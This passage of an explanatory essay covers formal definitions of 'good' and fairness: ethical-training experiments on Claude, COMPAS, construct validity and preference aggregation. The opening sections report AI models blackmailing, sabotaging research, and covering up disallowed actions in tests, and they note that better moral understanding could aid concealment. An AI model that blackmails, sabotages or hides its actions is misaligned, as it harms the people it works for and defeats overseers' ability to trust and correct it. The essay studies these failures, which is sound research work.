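| Similar examples that also explained the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those explanations | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but in the tests the model itself had to act, using software tools. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the larger set of scenarios similar to the tests, with about a 28th as much text. It also produced better results on a separate, broader assessment, whereas training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on such assessments.

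The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. As a last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

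We would expect this if the model had a concept of acting ethically that covered both its advice and its own conduct. But it could also have learned something narrower, such as a habit of considering objections before acting. The constitution also sets the standard, so the experiments show that a model can generalise Anthropic's account of good behaviour, but not that learners trained elsewhere would arrive at the same one.

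Two other results count against a fully general concept. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model with a firm idea of what is wrong shouldn't behave worse because its name has changed. Models, even the later Claude Opus 4.5, also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". A model could therefore know what Claude was supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs.

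Later experience at the same company was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because some ethical training can generalize widely even if most of it doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training examples and reported that most of the improvement depended on getting the details right.

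Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their thinking internally, a good written explanation becomes weaker evidence of why a model acted, so researchers also need to examine the model's internal activity.

### Knowing what is good and acting on it

A language model that can write a convincing villain must represent the difference between cruel and kind behaviour well enough to select the cruel option rather than produce it by chance. Con artists similarly use a good understanding of trust to steal. They have to know what makes a promise sound sincere and which lies would upset the victim.

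Some AI systems have already shown this gap. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A system could do this by imitating cover-ups in its training data, but a successful cover-up usually requires some representation of what people would object to. A more accurate concept of what people object to could make such a system better at hiding its actions.

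Finding a direction for "good" in a model's activity, as some studies of moral concepts tried to do, would not be enough to show that the model is aligned. If researchers strengthened that direction and the model only used more moral language, its concept of good would have little influence on its actions.

A concept that influences a model's decisions can still fail when the model relies on it heavily. Kulveit writes that the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an older model, led some people to think that training had found a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they were right, people could give more decisions to similar systems with less risk. Kulveit doesn't know whether they were right, and worries that the concept could fail under strong optimisation, as an image classifier's concept of an apple does. One commenter guessed that different kinds of learners would not robustly converge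 on a concept of "good", but thought it might be natural for a learner trying to predict people.

Testers can measure whether a model knows the right action separately from whether it takes it. They could write pairs of closely matched dilemmas, ask the model which action is right in one of each pair, and let it act in the other with a prompt that doesn't mention ethics. Suppose the model identifies the right action 98% of the time but takes it only 80% of the time. A better definition of "good" could raise the first figure by at most two percentage points and might not raise the second at all.

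## Choosing and checking a formal definition

The standard for comparing definitions of "good" depends on what kind of concept "good" is. If a concept is a natural abstraction, a definition of it can be right or wrong, and researchers can find out which, as they did for temperature.

If a society made a concept and agrees about it, a definition of that concept is correct for a particular community at a particular time. In England, "an adult is anyone aged 21 or over" was correct in law on 31 December 1969 and wrong the next day, when the age of majority fell to 18. A lawyer could find either age by looking up the law, but not by running an experiment.

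If people dispute a concept, any single definition of it favors one side, and making the definition more precise won't make it neutral. Its author can acknowledge this or leave the disputed part for someone else to settle.

### The formalism trap

An engineer who treats a disputed concept the way they would treat temperature risks mistaking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a social concept, which Selbst and colleagues call the formalism trap.

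We can't choose between conflicting formulas by mathematics alone, so the choice has to depend on the setting. Software that screens job applications can reject a good applicant, who then has no further chance, or pass a weak one, which takes a little of an interviewer's time. Its designers might reasonably worry most about wrongful rejections. A score that helps judges decide whom to detain before trial can also be wrong in two ways, but a false alarm there keeps someone in jail. A measure of fairness that suits one setting may therefore be a bad choice for the other.

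More fundamentally, there may be no formula that describes fairness adequately, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable. Dismissal law shows that procedure matters, since the same dismissal can be legal or illegal depending on the employer's reason. Context matters too. Everyone discriminates in the sense of telling things apart, but the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people who object to discrimination mean *wrongful* discrimination, and that only cultural context determines which distinctions are wrongful. American discrimination law also depends on context, with different rules for different attributes (such as race, disability or religion), areas of life (such as school, work or housing), and sizes and types of organisation.

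Fairness is contestable because people can change what counts as fair, and Selbst and colleagues think a liberal society depends on people being free to do so. They argue that fixing one definition in code without an open process violates democratic ideals.

Once developers agree that fairness can have a mathematical definition, they may call any system that contains one "fair" and move on. Sociologists of technology call this rhetorical closure. The developers can easily miss the mistake because they have redefined the problem as something a computer can solve, which makes it look solved.

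### What a formula can still do

The strongest reply is that a formula can be useful without giving the whole meaning of a word. Selbst and colleagues largely accept this, and say that avoiding the trap doesn't require rejecting mathematics. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) adds that formal models can bring out legitimate disagreements about what a concept like fairness means.

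The argument over the COMPAS risk score is a good example. ProPublica wanted equal error rates across groups, while Northpointe wanted a high score to mean the same thing in each group. An imperfect score can't do both if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another will reoffend, and in both groups the score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. The error rates are equal, but 80% of the people flagged in the first group will reoffend, compared with 50% in the second.

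| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag means an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and a 50% chance in the other. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) recounts how several papers proved that, when groups reoffend at different rates, a score like COMPAS can't have both equal error rates and flags that mean the same chance of reoffending in each group, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. The proof doesn't define fairness, but it shows that people have to choose between the two properties, because better engineering won't remove the conflict.

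Writing a formula also makes it harder for people to argue without noticing that they mean different things by the same word. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) point out that lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists use "fairness" for different things. They attribute part of the bitterness over COMPAS to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness.

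A formal framework can also list the choices that a definition leaves open. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human--computer interaction* describes free-market and socialist conceptions of justice. Both concern the distribution of material goods to individuals within a society, but the first bases it on success in the market and the second on need. A definition could fix what the two conceptions share and leave the basis of distribution as a setting for a parliament to choose.

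But a court that uses a risk score needs one threshold, so someone has to make the choice even if a paper leaves it open. Selbst and colleagues suggest making the value judgements in a score visible, so that people can redesign it when circumstances change. They would also give defence lawyers a formal chance to challenge a score before the judge, because of errors in the data or something particular about the client, which could let the court consider some of what the formula leaves out.

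### When to write the formula

Wentworth's rule is that researchers should add formality only when it is the *right* formality, and until then sketch the argument at the level of precision they are sure of. In a 2023 exchange with critics, he complained that academics often add an ad hoc formula to turn a sketch into a full proof, even if the formula matches reality badly.

The critics agreed that this happens, but thought that more precision would lead to useful results sooner. They also warned that people can think about important problems indefinitely without producing anything that others can use. The history of natural latents partly supports both sides. Wentworth's early theorems needed infinite limits that later work dropped, so polishing them would have been a waste. But the critics could identify that weakness only because the theorems were precise enough to examine.

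The rule of waiting for the right formal definition makes sense for a concept like "object", which probably has one. There may never be a right definition of fairness, and courts and employers have to make decisions about it anyway. For a disputed concept, using a provisional formula and stating what it leaves out seems better than waiting.

### Misabstraction

A reasonable formula can still fail because its designers didn't know enough about the place where people would use it. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this a misabstraction, meaning a representation that omits critical information about its context and causes problems when people use it there. Designers leave out details of a workplace or public service to make the task manageable, and the organisation then uses the result in the original setting, where those details still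 matter.

To find misabstractions, de Troya and colleagues identify five things:

1. the level at which something is missing, which may be the algorithm, its daily operation, the organisation or the law
2. the missing fact
3. the mismatch this creates between the designers' picture and the place of use
4. the resulting limitation of the system
5. the consequences, including any at other levels

They applied this to the documents in which UWV, the Dutch public employment service, invited companies to build a system for matching jobseekers with vacancies. The documents said that standardised data would improve the quality of the matches, but included no measure of quality and no minimum standard. Caseworkers were invited to send feedback on the matches, but the system didn't have to show why it had made them. The documents included no way for jobseekers to complain. They covered data protection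 law in detail but didn't mention anti-discrimination law. A supplier could have met every requirement with a system that worked badly for older people.

Nobody had built the system yet, so the study found gaps in a specification, not actual harm. UWV might also have had a complaints department and legal duties that the documents didn't mention. A more general weakness of the method is that someone has to decide which omissions are critical, since every abstraction omits nearly everything. The method is most useful before anyone signs a contract, when caseworkers and jobseekers can still read the specification and say what is missing.

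### Construct validity

Social scientists often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a concept a construct, and construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach adapted the idea for computer science. They stress that validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence.

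A measurement should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results if the thing measured hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring something else.

A reliable measurement can still be of the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity.

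| Aspect | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | A chief executive should have a higher social and economic status than a barista |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else | Income alone gives too low a status to a wealthy artist who earns little |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with other sound measures | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low score |
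| Discriminant | Whether it follows something it shouldn't | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts that it doesn't use | Height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports well-founded theories | People of lower status should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Schools that depend on test scores teach to the test |

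An example from American health care shows why accurate prediction isn't enough. Some programmes give extra help to the patients with the greatest medical needs, and choose them using a model that predicts their medical costs. But Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on white patients who were equally ill. Jacobs and Wallach describe a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The model could have predicted costs perfectly and still missed people who needed help.

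Jacobs and Wallach treat contestedness as part of content validity. If people understand a concept in conflicting ways, no single measure can cover it completely. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that whoever proposes a measure state which understanding it follows, so that readers can tell whether they object to the measurement or to the values behind it. In the COMPAS case the objection was about values, because each side's formula fitted its own idea of fairness quite well. Some researchers refuse to measure a contested concept until everyone agrees on what it means, which Jacobs and Wallach consider impractical.

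Many researchers skip this step. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, say that people who design tests of unfairness often don't spell out the concept. Annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* labelled 281 papers by what a system was meant to be aligned to, and they most often used the label "underspecified". The problem also affects language models that grade other models' answers, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these graders.

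Agreement between measures of the same concept, known as convergent validity, can mislead when the measures share the same flaws. COMPAS counts people as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years. Other scores that rely on arrests would probably agree with it, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. Agreement between language models trained on the same web pages is weak evidence for much the same reason.

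### Four results and what to do with each

The tests for convergence and construction can have four main results, and each calls for a different kind of definition.

| Result | Form of the definition | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translatable between learners | A formula over stated parts of the world, with its error in bits | Divide the world in another reasonable way and measure the errors again | The errors grow sharply or the verdicts change |
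| Convergent only among similar learners | A formula or trained classifier, with the learners and inputs it holds for | Vary the learners, then search for inputs on which they disagree | A strong search finds many such inputs |
| Constructed but settled | A rule with its place, date, source and procedure | Give new cases to the people who apply the rule | They decide differently, or the rule has changed |
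| Contested | Several definitions side by side, or one that states its side and who chose it | Question the same people repeatedly, and run every version on the same cases | A single score conceals steady disagreement |

A robot's concept of a solid object could take the first form. Its designers would specify how precisely the position of one end of an object must determine the position of the other, then test the definition by cutting objects in different places. An image classifier's concept of an apple could take the second form, with a note that it holds for ordinary photographs but not for altered ones.

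Settled concepts need a definition that is easy to update. For example, a program that stores customers' dates of birth and looks up the current rule for adulthood is better than one that permanently labels each customer as an adult or a child, because those labels will become wrong when a child grows up or the law changes.

Fairness is a contested concept, so an employer could report how its hiring software performs under several definitions of it, and name the person or body that chose between them. Comparing the results also shows how much the dispute matters in practice. If three definitions give the same result for 97% of applicants, people can concentrate on the other 3%.

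One word may need several of these forms. A filter for harmful advice could take poisonous doses from toxicology and the list of illegal drugs from a particular country's law, but its makers would still need an openly stated policy on cruel jokes. Agency may also need more than one form, because a test for it can be exact only after its author chooses a reference frame, for example by saying whether a thermostat's designers are part of the system.

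When learners converge on a concept but people still disagree about it, which result matters more depends on the definition's purpose. A company can predict complaints about its software without settling the dispute over fairness, but it has to take a side to certify the software as fair.

### When 60% choose the same answer

A standard method for training language models uses a formula that can't distinguish a dispute from a mild shared preference. People compare two answers to a question and choose one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is

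P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60% of choices favour A, the gap between the rewards is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

Suppose each person in one group chooses A 60% of the time, while in a second group 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. The gap is 0.405 for both groups, which represents a mild preference for A. That describes everyone in the first group but no one in the second, because each person there always makes the same choice.

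Asking each person twice separates the two cases. People with settled opinions give the same answer both times, while people who waver do so with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

| | Everyone wavers | Opinions are settled |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for A | 60% | 60% |
| Reward gap | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Same answer when asked twice | 52% | 100% |

When people split over a moral choice, some of the split comes from settled disagreement and some from individuals wavering. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the cases over two weeks. In one case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited seven. They also differed in a few other ways. About 63% of choices favoured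 the first patient, and on average each person gave their own more usual answer 85.8% of the time. That figure would have been about 65% if everyone had been wavering, so most of the split came from settled disagreement. In cases where nearly everyone chose the same patient, people were at least 99% consistent.

This part of the study had only 82 participants, and the patients were imaginary. But it shows that the check is practical and that the usual method, a single round of questions, misses important changes in people's answers. People changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult, so some of the changes may reflect hard choices rather than carelessness.

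Consistent answers don't prove that a disagreement is about values, because someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time will answer as consistently as someone with a firm conviction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement that arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs. Researchers can clarify the instructions and ask again to see whether the disagreement remains.

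Once researchers know that there is a dispute, they still have to decide how to combine the answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of readers, who assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| Readers | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
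| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but in direct comparisons they narrowly beat both short and long ones, with 50.3% of choices, because two of the three groups slightly prefer them in each comparison. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, would therefore favour medium summaries, which no group likes much. The result can also depend on which other answers are in the data. In another example, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

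Shirali and colleagues show that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous choices, however many there are, but that recording even two choices by the same person helps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that separate choices between pairs can't identify the different types of people, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers to do so. In both cases, the extra information comes from linking several judgements to one person.

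Choosing the average reward also means taking a side, because it gives more weight to people with strong preferences, whereas a vote counts everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues have a mathematical reason to prefer it, but readers in the third group might still ask why other people's strong preferences should count for more than their own mild ones.

### Definitions that change what they define

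Even a definition that passes every check may stop fitting once institutions adopt it. People change in response to how others classify them, which Hacking calls looping, and a formula gives them an exact target. Selbst and colleagues mention people who manipulate their credit scores and researchers who inflate their publication counts. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who understand how the answer will be used have a good reason to lie, and if they do lie, the score becomes less accurate than it was in trials with honest answers.

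Using a formal measure can also change an institution. Selbst and colleagues list seven reasons for punishing people, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score mainly concerns whether someone is dangerous. A judge who has a score for danger but not for rehabilitation may start to give danger more weight, even though no legislature has decided that it matters more.

These effects can also spoil later tests for convergence. Suppose courts and police record reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and developers train ten new models on those records. The models will probably agree about who is likely to "reoffend", but only because they all learned the official definition. Researchers who want to know whether the concept existed before the definition need records from before its adoption, or from places that never adopted it.

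An institution can watch for such changes by keeping a second measure with no rewards or penalties attached. A school district that judges teachers by test results could give a different test to a random sample of pupils each year and never use the results to judge anyone. If scores rise on the official test but not on the other, teachers have probably become better at preparing pupils for the official test but no better at teaching.
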